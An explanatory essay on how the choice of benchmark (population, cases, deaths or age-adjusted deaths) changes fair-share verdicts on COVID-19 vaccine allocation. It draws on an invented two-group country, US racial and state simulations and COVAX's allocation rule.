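# Choosing a benchmark for fair shares: population, deaths and why the verdict depends on the baseline

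## Shares, benchmarks and a running example

Fair division is the study of how to split something scarce among people who all have some reason to want it. When the good is a vaccine or a health budget, people usually argue about fairness by comparing a group's share of the good with its share of a benchmark, such as the population or deaths from the disease. If the group's share of the good is smaller than its share of the benchmark, the division looks unfair to that group.

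Whether a division looks generous or stingy can depend on the benchmark. In *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines*, Pathak, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) simulated how the US government's 2018 guidelines for pandemic influenza would ration a COVID-19 vaccine. They found that about 18% of doses would go to Black and Indigenous people, who made up 15.5% of the population and 24.6% of the deaths.

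Officials and their critics had much the same argument in public that winter. The US government had decided to split the first doses among the states by adult population, which Alex Azar, then the health secretary, called "the fairest approach". *Vaccine rollout could ease crisis, but who gets it first?* (Johnson and Forster, 2020) reports both his claim and a reply from Harald Schmidt, a medical ethicist who had worked on the simulation. Schmidt objected to the choice of benchmark, which he could have done even if he and Azar agreed on every number. Some states, such as New Mexico, have a larger share of vulnerable people, and he argued that a split by population leaves those people facing more rationing.

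### The fair-share ratio

A benchmark is a reference distribution: a list of shares, one for each group, that add up to 100%. The fair-share ratio compares an allocation with it, group by group:

fair-share ratio = group's share of the good ÷ group's share of the benchmark

Group *i*'s ratio is $r_i = a_i / b_i$, where $a_i$ is its share of the good and $b_i$ is its share of the benchmark. A ratio of 1 means the group's share of the good is exactly proportional, and a ratio of 0.80 means it is a fifth less than proportional. The proportional rule makes every group's ratio equal to 1.

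The groups' ratios, weighted by their benchmark shares, always sum to 1, since $\sum b_i (a_i/b_i) = \sum a_i = 1$. So if one group's ratio is above 1, at least one other group's ratio must be below 1.

In book five of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that a just distribution involves at least two persons and two things, and that the ratio between the things must equal the ratio between the persons. For two groups, this is the proportional rule that A's doses divided by B's doses should equal A's benchmark count divided by B's. He also says that people quarrel because they all agree shares should follow worth of some kind but measure worth differently. Democrats measure it by free birth, oligarchs by wealth, and others by noble birth or virtue.

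Medical researchers use the same ratio to study who takes part in clinical trials. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* divides a group's share of trial participants by its share of the people with the disease, and calls the result the participation-to-prevalence ratio. By convention, a group is under-represented if the ratio is below 0.8 and over-represented if it is above 1.2. One could also subtract the shares, but a group that makes up 1% of patients and 0.5% of participants would then show a gap of only half a percentage point, even though it has half its proportional share.

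### An invented country

This invented example uses round numbers to keep the sums easy. A country of 100 million people has two groups, A and B, and faces a disease that kills the old far more often than the young. Expected deaths are the deaths that would occur if nobody got a vaccine.

| Group | People | Expected deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 65 | 20 million | 20,000 | 100 |
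| A, over 65 | 5 million | 20,000 | 400 |
| **A, total** | **25 million** | **40,000** | **160** |
| B, under 65 | 50 million | 10,000 | 20 |
| B, over 65 | 25 million | 50,000 | 200 |
| **B, total** | **75 million** | **60,000** | **80** |

The government has 30 million doses. Each dose covers one person, and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths among those who get it. Group A has 25% of the people and 40% of the deaths. (B is the older group, so the plain death count understates how much more dangerous the disease is for someone in A than for someone of the same age in B. Age adjustment is the usual way of correcting for this.)

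Suppose A gets 32% of the doses, which is 9.6 million, and B gets the other 20.4 million.

| Benchmark | A's ratio | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 32 ÷ 25 = 1.28 | 68 ÷ 75 = 0.91 |
| Deaths | 32 ÷ 40 = 0.80 | 68 ÷ 60 = 1.13 |

When A gets 32% of the doses, its people can correctly complain that they are getting a fifth less than their share of the deaths, and people in B can correctly complain that they are getting about 9% less than their share of the population. Both groups fall short by these measures whenever A's share is strictly between 25% and 40%. If A gets less than 25%, it is short by both benchmarks, and if it gets more than 40%, B is. The choice of benchmark determines who gets 4.5 million doses, the difference between the 7.5 million A would get by population and the 12 million it would get by deaths.

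California's real figures were close to these. The Office of the Governor of California's *California Leads with Public Health and Vaccine Equity* (2021) reported that 40% of the state's COVID-19 cases and deaths had occurred in the quarter of the state with the lowest scores on an index of healthy living conditions. That quarter had received 1.6 million doses when the state had administered nearly 10 million, so its share was around 16%. If about a quarter of the state's people lived there, that share was well below both benchmarks. The state then set aside 40% of doses for it, which gives a ratio of 1.00 by deaths and about 1.60 by population. Someone who thought population was the right benchmark could have supported an increase to about 25% and objected to the rest.

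Sometimes the benchmarks nearly coincide, so the choice between them makes little difference. In Mississippi, according to early figures from KFF, a health-policy research organisation, Black people had received 22% of vaccinations while making up 38% of the population, 38% of cases and 40% of deaths. The ratio of their vaccination share to their benchmark share is between 0.55 and 0.58, whichever benchmark we use.

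### Two elementary facts

No allocation can be proportional to two different benchmarks at once. When an allocation is proportional to a benchmark, each group's share of the good equals its share of that benchmark. If it were proportional to two benchmarks, each group would have the same share of both, so the benchmarks would be the same.

Whenever two benchmarks differ, some group can complain that it received less than one of them would give it. To prevent every such complaint, each group would need at least the larger of its two benchmark shares. In the invented country, that means 40% for A and 75% for B, or 115% of the supply. This would take 34.5 million doses, and the government has 30 million. The larger shares always add up to more than 100% because switching benchmarks raises some groups' shares and lowers others' by the same total. Giving every group its larger share includes the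 increases without the matching decreases.

Every allocation is proportional to some benchmark, because it is proportional to itself. If the benchmark is the shares people actually received, the ratio of each share to its benchmark is 1.

An official can make an allocation look fair by choosing a benchmark to fit it. Suppose A has received 32%. A benchmark that gives deaths a weight of 7/15 and population a weight of 8/15 puts A's share at exactly 32%. The official can then say that the allocation balances need against population, with a fair-share ratio of 1.00 for everyone. That ratio is no evidence of fairness if the official chose the weights to fit the allocation, but it may be strong evidence if there was a good reason for them beforehand. A benchmark therefore needs a justification that does not depend on the allocation it is used to judge.

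The legal scholar Peter Westen made a broader form of this complaint in 1982 against the principle that likes should be treated alike. Westen argued that the principle has no content until an outside standard settles which people are alike, and that it adds nothing once we have that standard. Westen wanted to drop the rhetoric of equality altogether. *In Defense of Equality*, published in the Michigan Law Review, replies that this proves only that equality is not enough by itself, and that we still need it because we have no other concept for recognizing that different treatment matters. The reply seems the better guide for benchmarks. A ratio of 0.80 does not establish wrongdoing, but it gives the group a reason to ask for an explanation, which others can then examine.

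Clinical trials provide an example of an independent justification. *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2026) compares women's share of trial participants with their share of the people who have the disease. When enrolment matches the patients, researchers have a better chance of noticing that a drug works differently in women and men. That reason doesn't depend on who deserves a place in a trial, and it makes the patients, rather than the general population, a sensible benchmark. Zaaijer and Groen still call this "a pragmatic benchmark rather than a definitive standard", since the recorded number of patients depends on who sees a doctor and whom the doctor diagnoses. The justification is harder to supply for vaccines because the purpose is itself in dispute.

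### What to count, among whom, and at which stage

A claim about a group's fair share depends on what we count, how we define the groups, and whether we compare doses offered or doses received. People often confuse these choices, and then argue about the benchmark when they disagree about something else.

Sen (2002) writes in *Why health equity?* that equality "does not have much cutting power" until someone specifies what is to be equal. Sen, an economist and philosopher, distinguishes the resources a society provides for health from the health that people achieve, and equal resources can leave people with unequal health. In *Freer than others*, in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses one of Sen's examples. People of different weight, age and health need different amounts of food, so equal rations mean unequal nutrition. Equal vaccine doses can likewise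 leave death rates unequal. If A and B got equal doses per head and each handed them out at random, deaths would fall by 27% in both groups, and people in A would still die at twice the rate of people in B.

Even "population" can mean different numbers. The American split of 2020 counted only adults, who were hard for the planners to count. The Department of War's *Pro Rata Vaccine Distribution is Fair, Equitable* explains that the Defense Department's people overlapped with those of the veterans' health service and the states, so the planners used an approximation. Then in January 2021 Azar announced that the government would soon allocate doses by the number of people aged 65 and over and the pace at which each state was using its doses, according to CIDRAP's *US COVID-19 vaccine strategy pivots to target those 65 and up*. In the invented country, switching from everyone to the over-65s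 cuts A's population share from 25% to 17%. If A were allocated 32% of the doses, its ratio would rise from 1.28 to 1.92 with no change in the doses.

A less visible choice about whom to count can reverse the verdict. In 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, published each racial group's share of COVID-19 deaths beside a population figure that weighted every county by its share of those deaths. Cowger, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Weighted and Unweighted Population Data to Assess Inequities*, redid the comparison with ordinary census figures. The ratio here measures a burden, so a value above 1 means the group's share of deaths exceeds its share of the population.

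| Group | Share of deaths | Ratio, CDC's weighted population | Ratio, census population |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.3% | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| Black | 22.4% | 1.23 | 1.79 |

White people look the harder hit of the two groups on the weighted figures, but on the census figures they account for fewer deaths than their share of the population would predict. The weighted figures show how the groups would compare if they all lived in the same places. Cowger and colleagues object that segregation is part of how the inequality arises, so adjusting for place hides some of what the comparison should reveal. That objection looks right for judging the national toll, though the weighted figures could still help show what differences remain within the hardest-hit counties.

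The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of benchmark. A merged group's ratio is the average of its parts' ratios, weighted by their benchmark shares, so a large category can have a ratio of 1.00 while one group within it is well below that. In one simulation by Pathak and colleagues, which set aside extra doses for deprived neighbourhoods, Black and Indigenous people together still received a smaller share of doses than their share of deaths. With Hispanic people added to the category, the combined group's share of doses was larger than its share of deaths.

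One can also divide the population by age. If the invented country allocates its doses strictly by population, 7.5 million to A and 22.5 million to B, and each group vaccinates its oldest members first, the population ratios for A and B are exactly 1.00. But people over 65 get 27.5 million of the 30 million doses, about three times their population share, and people under 65 get about an eighth of theirs. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the young have a claim to equal treatment with the old in this case, which one can't determine from the ratio.

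People who are offered a vaccine do not always get one. Early in the American campaign, non-Hispanic Black people made up 12.5% of the population but 5.4% of vaccine recipients, according to the American Action Forum's *Has COVID-19 Vaccine Distribution Been Equitable?*, although the data gave a specific race for only about two-fifths of recipients. The think tank attributes part of the disparity to people refusing a vaccine that was available to them, which it calls a problem of trust rather than access, but it also mentions barriers such as online booking. Refusal probably explains the smaller part of the disparity. *Racial disparities in Phase 1 COVID-19 vaccine shipments to Neighborhood sites* reports that during the first year the difference between Black and White Americans in stated hesitancy shrank only slightly, while the difference in vaccination fell by over 90%.

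Doses can also miss the people they were meant for, even when the offer looks fair. WRAL reported that when Dallas County planned a vaccination hub in a largely African American and Latino neighbourhood, the sign-up link quickly spread through wealthier, whiter districts. Counting doses by location would have credited the neighbourhood with injections that went to other people. Deliveries between countries can also fall far short of what was offered. Daily Sabah reported that the European Union had made 380 million doses available to poorer nations by the end of 2021, but only 255 million had arrived.

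Comparing doses offered tests whether the allocator followed a fair rule, while comparing doses received shows who ended up protected. Vaccination records alone don't show why the two differ. *Inequities in COVID-19 Vaccination Rates in the 9 Largest US Cities* found higher vaccination rates in communities with lower burdens of the disease, but could not separate the effects of supply from those of demand.

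Suppose the government in the invented country offers A its full death share, 12 million doses, and people in A take up 9 million of them while B uses all of its 18 million. By deaths, A's ratio is 1.00 for doses offered and 0.83 for doses received. If the government passes the 3 million leftover doses to B, A's ratio for doses received drops to 0.75. Pathak and colleagues also raise the question of what happens to leftover doses.

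## One vaccine plan judged against population, cases and deaths

In September 2020, the committees planning how the United States would ration a COVID-19 vaccine were still revising their drafts, so Pathak and colleagues used the 2018 influenza guidelines, the closest finished plan. They compared the resulting allocation with several benchmarks, first for racial groups and then for states.

### The plan and the simulation

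The CDC's *Interim Updated Planning Guidance on Allocating and Targeting Pandemic Influenza Vaccine* (2018) sorts everyone in the country into five tiers. For a severe pandemic they are:

| Tier | Who is in it | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical health workers, emergency services, deployed military; pregnant women, infants and toddlers | 26 million |
| 2 | National Guard, utilities, mortuary and other essential workers; children with high-risk conditions; people living with young infants | 16 million |
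| 3 | Other critical workers; healthy children | 68 million |
| 4 | Adults with high-risk conditions; adults over 65 | 79 million |
| 5 | Healthy adults aged 19 to 64 | 132 million |

Anyone who belongs to two groups goes in the higher tier, and everyone in a tier has equal priority. If there are too few doses even for Tier 1, the CDC proposes an order within it that starts with front-line hospital staff.

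This order puts people over 65 in an odd place for COVID-19. They would be in Tier 2 in a mild pandemic, but in a severe one they drop to Tier 4, behind essential workers and all children. The CDC expected to revise the order once it knew whom a new virus was killing. Pathak and colleagues kept the order as written but replaced the list of high-risk conditions with one for COVID-19.

No dataset records each American's job, age, health and race together, so the researchers assembled one. They started with the American Community Survey for 2014 to 2018, a census survey with over 15 million records, each weighted to represent a number of people. The survey gives a person's industry but not whether their work is critical in a pandemic, so the researchers selected critical workers at random. For the 50,000 people who make pandemic vaccines and antivirals, for example, they picked records from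 pharmaceutical manufacturing until the weights added up to about 50,000.

The census records contain nothing about illness either, so the researchers used a separate federal health survey from 2018 to estimate the fraction of each demographic group (by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin) that had a condition such as cancer, diabetes, heart disease or obesity. They then used that fraction as the probability that a census record in the group counted as high-risk. The survey had no risk data for children, so the researchers gave them the rates for people aged 18 to 24.

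The simulation then hands out doses tier by tier, at random within each tier. The researchers varied the supply from zero to about 325 million doses, enough for everyone, and calculated each group's share at each supply level.

### Three verdicts on the same doses

Of 100 million doses, about 17.5 million would go to Black and Indigenous people (the study counts American Indians and Alaska Natives as Indigenous). The last benchmark in this table adjusts the share of deaths for age differences between the groups.

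| Benchmark | Black and Indigenous share | Fair-share ratio | Doses if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 15.5% | 1.13 | 15.5 million |
| COVID-19 deaths | 24.6% | 0.71 | 24.6 million |
| Age-adjusted COVID-19 deaths | 28.7% | 0.61 | 28.7 million |

So the plan gives them 2 million doses more than their population share, and 11 million fewer than their age-adjusted death share.

The plan doesn't mention race, but age probably explains a large part of the extra 2 million doses. The early tiers consist mostly of children and people of working age, and at most levels of supply the average recipient is younger than the average American. Black and Indigenous Americans are younger on average than white Americans, so prioritising younger people also favours them. Pathak and colleagues report the ages but do not test this explanation.

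The ratios also depend on the number of doses. The Black and Indigenous share of doses levels off at around 18% once Tier 1 is complete, then falls back to 15.5% as supply approaches enough for the whole population. When everyone has had a dose, the ratio by population must be 1.00 and the ratio by deaths must be 0.63, which is lower than it was at 100 million doses. It would be hard to call that unfair to Black and Indigenous people, since all of them would be vaccinated, so a low ratio by deaths is a reason for complaint only while doses are scarce. Beyond roughly 205 million doses, even a plan that vaccinated all of the roughly 50 million Black and Indigenous people first could not bring their share of doses up to their share of deaths.

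The result also depends on which groups are counted together. When the researchers add Hispanic people to the category, its share of the population rises to 32%, its share of deaths to 43.8% and its share of age-adjusted deaths to 58.6%. If everyone had the same chance of a dose, the ratio of dose share to death share would be 0.63 for Black and Indigenous people and 0.73 for the wider category, so the wider category's shortfall would look smaller. With age-adjusted deaths, the two ratios would be almost identical, at 0.54 and 0.55. The people added make up about 16.5% of the population, 19% of deaths and 30% of age-adjusted deaths. Hispanic Americans are relatively young, so their extra risk shows up mainly in comparisons with people of the same age.

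The researchers also grouped people by deprivation, scoring households on income, education, housing and similar measures. The most deprived 30% get less than 30% of the doses until the supply passes 26 million, and about 30% for some time after that. So while Tier 1 is being vaccinated, the same plan gives Black and Indigenous people more than their population share and the most deprived people less than theirs.

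### The same plan by state

For the states, Pathak and colleagues used total deaths, without age adjustment, and added confirmed cases as a benchmark. These are some of the ratios when the country has 20 million doses, which is not quite enough for Tier 1:

| State | By population | By cases | By deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Louisiana | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Michigan | 0.96 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
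| Florida | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| Montana | 1.02 | 3.12 | 6.79 |

New York and Montana get almost the same number of doses per head, but measured by deaths, New York gets less than a third of its share and Montana gets nearly seven times its share. Across all the states, the ratios range from 0.87 in Nevada to 1.27 in Alaska by population, and from 0.28 in New Jersey to 22.21 in Hawaii by deaths.

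The population ratios sit near 1 because the plan allocates doses by job, age and health, and every state has nurses, toddlers and police officers in roughly similar proportions. Nothing in it responds to where the virus has been. The ratio by deaths, on the other hand, includes the state's own death rate. If $a_i$ is state *i*'s share of doses, $p_i$ its share of the population and $d_i$ its share of deaths, then

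$$\frac{a_i}{d_i} = \frac{a_i}{p_i} \times \frac{p_i}{d_i}$$

and the last term is the national death rate divided by the state's. With $a_i/p_i$ close to 1 everywhere, nearly all the variation comes from that term. The figures imply that New York's death rate was about 3.2 times the national one and Montana's about a seventh of it. The wide spread in the ratios by deaths therefore mostly describes the epidemic, and would look much the same under any plan that gave states similar numbers of doses per head.

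The small differences in the population ratios do come from the plan. With 50 million doses, the country is partway through Tier 3, which is nearly all children. Utah's ratio rises from 1.12 to 1.22, while Vermont's falls from 0.93 to 0.85, presumably because children make up a much larger share of Utah's population.

Cases and deaths can differ as measures of how hard a state has been hit. Michigan gets more than its share by cases and less by deaths, while the reverse is true of Florida. Confirmed cases depend on testing, and tests were scarce in the spring of 2020, when Michigan had its first wave. Florida's big outbreak came in the summer, when tests were easier to get and some of the deaths it would cause had not yet happened. Because cases depend on testing, they look like the weaker benchmark, at least that early in a pandemic.

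The simulation's one departure from the CDC's plan is that it puts the whole country in a single queue. The CDC expected the government to divide doses among the states by population and leave each state to work through the tiers. Under that division, every state's population ratio would be 1.00. The ratios by deaths would barely change, with New York at 0.31, Louisiana at 0.55 and Montana at 6.66.

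*Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, an article on the bioethics of the real campaign, criticises the government for keeping to its split by population even when a fourth wave struck only some parts of the country. *Rationing safe and effective Covid-19 vaccines*, a follow-up by Schmidt, Pathak and colleagues from the original team, quantifies Schmidt's objection to that split. They estimated that the share of a state's people who belong to the most vulnerable quarter of the national population ranges from 12% in New Hampshire to 36% in New Mexico, and is above a quarter in 16 states.

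### How far to trust the simulation

Pathak and colleagues assigned jobs and illnesses partly by chance, and ran the assignment only once. This probably matters little with 15 million records, because random errors largely cancel out. That does not remove errors in the inputs, such as the census records yielding only 72,000 National Guard members for Tier 2 when the CDC expected 500,000. Mistakes of that size could not close the gap of 7 million doses between what Black and Indigenous people get and what they would get in proportion to their share of deaths. The finding that they get more than their population share is less secure, because its margin is only 2 million doses.

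The researchers also say they omit 8 million people in prisons, nursing homes, student housing and other group quarters, because the survey lacks most of the variables for them. In their appendix, however, they say only that these people get no deprivation score. If the appendix is right, the omission affects the results for deprived households but not the main comparison. Leaving out nursing-home residents altogether would be more serious, because residents and staff of long-term care facilities accounted for about 40% of American Covid-19 deaths by early 2021.

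The racial death shares end on 4 August 2020 and the state figures on 14 August, and both can change during an epidemic. The death shares also exclude people whose race was unknown, multiracial or outside the main categories. The simulation assumes everyone accepts the dose they are offered, although the researchers mention in their conclusion that Black and Hispanic adults had been less likely to take earlier vaccines.

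The biggest limit is that the country never used this plan for COVID-19. The first doses went to health workers and residents of long-term care facilities, and many states soon moved on to the elderly. An order that favours the old tends to favour white Americans, so there was no reason to expect the population ratio of 1.13 to hold for the actual rollout.

Pathak and colleagues write that the comparison with population "draws attention to the justification of the reference point", but they do not say which benchmark is right. They fairly clearly favor deaths, since they test a reserve of doses for deprived areas and measure how close it brings Black and Indigenous people's share of doses to their share of deaths. But they do not argue that doses should follow deaths, and a reader who prefers population as the benchmark could accept every number in the study.

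### Doses actually given

The team's next simulation, in *What prioritizing worse-off minority groups for COVID-19 vaccines means quantitatively* (Schmidt, Ünver and colleagues, 2020), used a newer plan from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, and widened the category to everyone except non-Hispanic white people. This group made up about 39% of the population, 49% of deaths and 65% of age-adjusted deaths. Even with a tenth of the supply reserved for vulnerable areas, its share of the doses roughly matched its share of the population. The ratios of its dose share to those three percentages were therefore about 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, close to the ratios for the influenza plan.

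Others repeated the comparison with real doses. Painter, Ussery and colleagues (2021), in *Demographic Characteristics of Persons Vaccinated During the First Month*, counted 12.9 million people who had received a dose by 14 January 2021. The American Action Forum set their figures beside population, deaths and age-adjusted deaths, and the ratios work out as follows:

| Group | Share of recipients | By population | By deaths | By age-adjusted deaths |
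|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.4% | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Hispanic | 11.5% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| White | 60.4% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.03 |

For Black and Hispanic people, the choice of benchmark no longer changes the verdict that they received too few doses, only the size of the shortfall. For white people, the verdict still depends heavily on the benchmark. The think tank concludes that white people received doses in proportion to their share of deaths, which is true of unadjusted deaths. By age-adjusted deaths, which the think tank itself had called the more equitable comparison, white people received twice their share.

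American Indians and Alaska Natives made up 2.0% of recipients and 0.7% of the population, a ratio of 2.9. Combining them with Black people, as the original study did, gives a ratio of 0.56 and hides that they were far above their population share while Black people were far below theirs.

Race was missing for 48% of recipients. Black people would have received their full population share only if about a fifth of those recipients were Black, nearly four times the proportion in the complete records. That seems unlikely, though the true ratio could easily be noticeably above 0.43.

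The American Action Forum also argues that the inequities look less pronounced when one considers who was eligible. The argument holds for Hispanic people, who were 10.6% of hospital workers and 3.0% of long-term care residents. It mostly fails for Black people, according to the think tank's own numbers. They were 12.5% of the population but 15.9% of hospital workers and 24.7% of long-term care staff, so their 5.4% share looks worse when compared with eligible workers. It looks better only when compared with long-term care residents, 9.4% of whom were Black.

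State data showed the same pattern. Ndugga, Pham and colleagues (2021) found in *Early State Vaccination Data Raise Warning Flags for Racial Equity* that Black people's share of vaccinations was below their share of cases in all 16 states they could compare, and below their share of deaths in 15. White people's share of vaccinations exceeded their share of cases in 13 of these states but their share of deaths in only 9, so the choice of benchmark changed the verdict for them in some states. By 1 February, 23 states were reporting, and Vermont was the only one where Black people's share of vaccinations was as large as their share of deaths (KFF, *Data as of February 1 on State Vaccinations by Race/Ethnicity*, 2021).

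Officials did not agree on which comparison to make. *Vaccination Equity by Design* (Underhill and Johnson, 2021) points out that the CDC used "vaccine equity" to mean preference for the people the disease had affected most, and "vaccine equality" to mean allocation by population. Maryland then proposed a "Vaccine Equity Index" that divides a group's share of vaccinated people by its share of the population, which measures what the CDC called equality. *COVID-19 Vaccine Administration, by Race and Ethnicity* (Wong, Dowler and colleagues, 2021) reports that North Carolina also measured its progress against population, even though Black people there had died at 1.6 times the rate of white people.

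By July 2022, 78% of Americans had received at least one dose. *Latest Data on COVID-19 Vaccinations by Race/Ethnicity* (Ndugga, Hill and colleagues, 2022) compares each group's share of vaccinated people nationally only with its share of the population. Black people were 10% of the vaccinated and 12% of the population, a ratio of 0.83, and Hispanic people were 21% and 19%, a ratio of 1.11. With so many people already vaccinated, a comparison with deaths would have meant little. Matching the death share that the American Action Forum had used would have required vaccinating about 97% of Black Americans, and matching the age-adjusted share would have required vaccinating 50% more Black people than lived in the country.

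## Population share as the benchmark

Officials often divide scarce vaccines between places by population. American planners recommended this for the states in the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Prioritizing COVID-19 vaccination efforts and dose allocation within Madagascar*, and the US government used adult population for the first COVID-19 doses. Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics*, note that the European Commission also split its doses among 27 countries by population. COVAX, the international pool that bought COVID-19 vaccine for rich and poor countries together, did the same at first.

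### From equal people to equal doses

The moral argument for population share has four premises:

1. Every person counts equally.
2. Every person has the same use for a dose.
3. People who count equally and have the same use for a good have equal claims to it, so they should get equal amounts, or equal chances if there isn't enough.
4. A group's claim is the sum of its members' claims.

If each person's claim has strength $c$ and group $i$ has $N_i$ people, the group's claim is $cN_i$. Its share of all the claims is $cN_i / \sum_j cN_j = N_i/N$, where $N$ is the total population. The $c$ cancels, so the allocator needs to know that the claims are equal but not how strong they are.

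Adding up individual claims also rules out giving every country the same amount. Nauru has about 11,000 people and Mexico about 129 million, so a person in Nauru would get roughly 12,000 times as much as a person in Mexico.

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that people count equally, but they disagree about whether everyone benefits equally from a dose. Taken literally, the claim that everyone does is plainly false for COVID-19. In the hypothetical country, a person over 65 in group A is 20 times as likely to die as a person under 65 in group B.

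A defender of population share can make the weaker claim that people's needs differ but nobody can yet measure the differences well enough to divide doses by them. This claim is more plausible, but it means the case for population share weakens as evidence about needs improves.

### COVAX's rule

The World Health Organization (WHO) led COVAX with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. WHO (2020) published COVAX's allocation rule that September. In the first phase, all countries would receive doses in step with one another, first to cover 3% of their people and then up to 20%. Risk would matter only in the second phase, when countries at higher risk could receive further doses faster. WHO proposed to judge that risk by how fast the virus was spreading, whether influenza was also circulating, how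 full the hospitals were and how strong the health system was.

The 3% was meant for front-line health and social care workers. Doctors, nurses, midwives and community health workers made up from almost none to about 3% of a country's population, and WHO chose the top of that range so that countries with many such workers would have enough. A country with few health workers would still get the full 3%. The 20% was meant to cover most health workers, people over 65 and younger people with dangerous medical conditions.

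WHO therefore used population partly as a rough measure of need, and acknowledged that the number of people at risk varies between countries. In the invented country, doses for 20% of each group would cover all 5 million people over 65 in group A but only 15 million of the 25 million in group B.

If the government splits all 30 million doses by population and both groups vaccinate their oldest members first, A starts on its under-65s while 2.5 million people over 65 in B, who are twice as likely to die, are still waiting. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* reports that in the real campaign, some territories likewise began vaccinating lower-priority groups before others had finished with higher-priority ones.

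WHO's other reasons were practical. The virus was everywhere, nobody knew where it would surge next, and with a fixed percentage, countries and manufacturers would know what to expect. WHO also hoped that a guaranteed share would persuade more countries to join.

Population figures are also harder to manipulate than the alternatives. A government that wants more doses can't easily inflate its population figure, but it has some control over how many deaths it attributes to COVID-19. WHO considered using death rates in the second phase but left them out because many countries' figures were missing or inconsistent.

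WHO's own ethics working group had ranked the aims differently that July. It listed population as one of several bases for allocation that people could call fair, but put the best outcome for ending the pandemic first and the greatest need second. Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO official, defended the plan in Pulitzer Center's *WHO Unveils Global Plan To Fairly Distribute COVID-19 Vaccine, but Challenges Await* (2020), arguing that outbreaks can appear suddenly in new places, so the first step should be to reduce risk quickly everywhere. In the same article, Ashish Jha, a public health dean, suggested that giving something to everyone may have been politically necessary.

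### What the pool delivered

COVAX expected to deliver up to 100 million doses by the end of March 2021 but delivered only 38 million, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. Meanwhile, most countries that could afford to bought directly from manufacturers. Of the first 700 million doses given worldwide, 87% went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2% to low-income countries. These groups had about 53% and 8.7% of the world's people, so their fair-share ratios by population were about 1.6 and 0.02.

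Those ratios cover every dose in the world, and COVAX's rule applied only to the doses in the pool. But the pool's deliveries were far from proportional too. Yoo, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*, list what each country had received by 23 January 2022. With a two-dose vaccine, covering 20% of a population takes 0.40 doses per person. These are some of the countries whose doses donors paid for:

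| Country | COVAX doses delivered per person |
|---|---|
| Laos | 0.70 |
| Nicaragua | 0.63 |
| Niger | 0.16 |
| Chad | 0.08 |
| Haiti | 0.07 |
| Cameroon | 0.05 |

Laos had received about 13 times as many doses per person as Cameroon. Overall, COVAX had delivered 61% of the doses it had allocated, and the poorest countries had one of the widest gaps between doses allocated and doses delivered. Deliveries fell short partly because a country needed an approved plan for using the vaccine before it could receive any. Supply shortages and export bans also delayed deliveries.

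The rule also sent vaccine to countries that already had plenty. In the second quarter of 2021, about 4.6 million COVAX doses went to Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea, all of which had their own contracts, while some poorer countries were still waiting for a first delivery. Heuberger, Forster and Frewer (2023) criticise these deliveries in *'Prioritized Distribution of Equal Shares'*. Britain received fewer than one COVAX dose per hundred people, so a fair-share ratio that counted only COVAX doses would have made it look badly treated.

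Heuberger and colleagues keep the 3% and 20% targets but change how countries reach them. The countries that face the greatest danger and have the weakest health systems would receive their doses first. A country that had already reached 3% with vaccine bought elsewhere would get nothing from the pool towards that target. Once everyone had reached 3%, the process would start again for the next target.

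Heuberger and colleagues keep population as the benchmark but apply it to all the vaccine a country has, which seems a clear improvement. If equal people should have equal protection, it's hard to see why doses from a private contract shouldn't count. Their claim that rich countries would certainly take part is less convincing. A government with good contracts of its own would be paying into a pool and expecting nothing from it until most other countries had caught up, so it would have to value the pool as insurance or as aid.

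### Equal concern and unequal need

Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020), mostly philosophers and bioethicists, objected to WHO's plan in *Science* while WHO was still revising it. They accept that everyone deserves equal moral concern but deny that this requires equal quantities of vaccine. Two countries with the same population can face very different levels of early death and economic damage, and aid usually goes where the problem is worst. They say it would be unethical to distribute HIV drugs by population rather than by how much HIV each country has, and that COVID-19 vaccine should likewise be distributed according to how severe the pandemic is in each country.

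In the Pulitzer Center article, Emanuel compares WHO to a doctor who gives everyone in a crowded emergency room three minutes instead of starting with the sickest. *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?* distinguishes horizontal equity, which means similar access for countries with similar needs, from vertical equity, which concerns priority among countries whose needs differ. In those terms, Emanuel is objecting that WHO's first phase ignored vertical equity.

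After the first vaccines arrived, several of the same authors made this argument again in *Covax must go beyond proportional allocation of covid vaccines* (Herzog, Norheim and colleagues, 2021). They asked why scarce doses should go to Taiwan, which had seven deaths at the time, or New Zealand, which had 25, rather than to countries with thousands. Whether a country should lose doses because it controlled the virus well is a separate dispute. Their alternative, the Fair Priority Model, would first send doses where each one prevents the most years of life lost.

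They also respond to the practical argument that only a simple measure like population can reassure countries that no country is being favoured. They reply that global health bodies already use years of life lost, national income and the poverty gap, and that WHO would need measures of risk in its second phase anyway. This is only partly convincing. The measures are familiar, but using the model requires a forecast of how much each dose would change them, and WHO had found even the existing death counts too unreliable to compare.

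Herzog and colleagues dispute the argument that rich countries would join only if they were guaranteed a share. They reply that doses for 20% of the population are too few to end an epidemic, and that rich countries could get more through their own contracts. They also argue that a self-interested country should prefer a pool that would put it first in a bad outbreak. That may be true of a country that expects to be hit hard, but New Zealand had good reason to prefer the fixed share.

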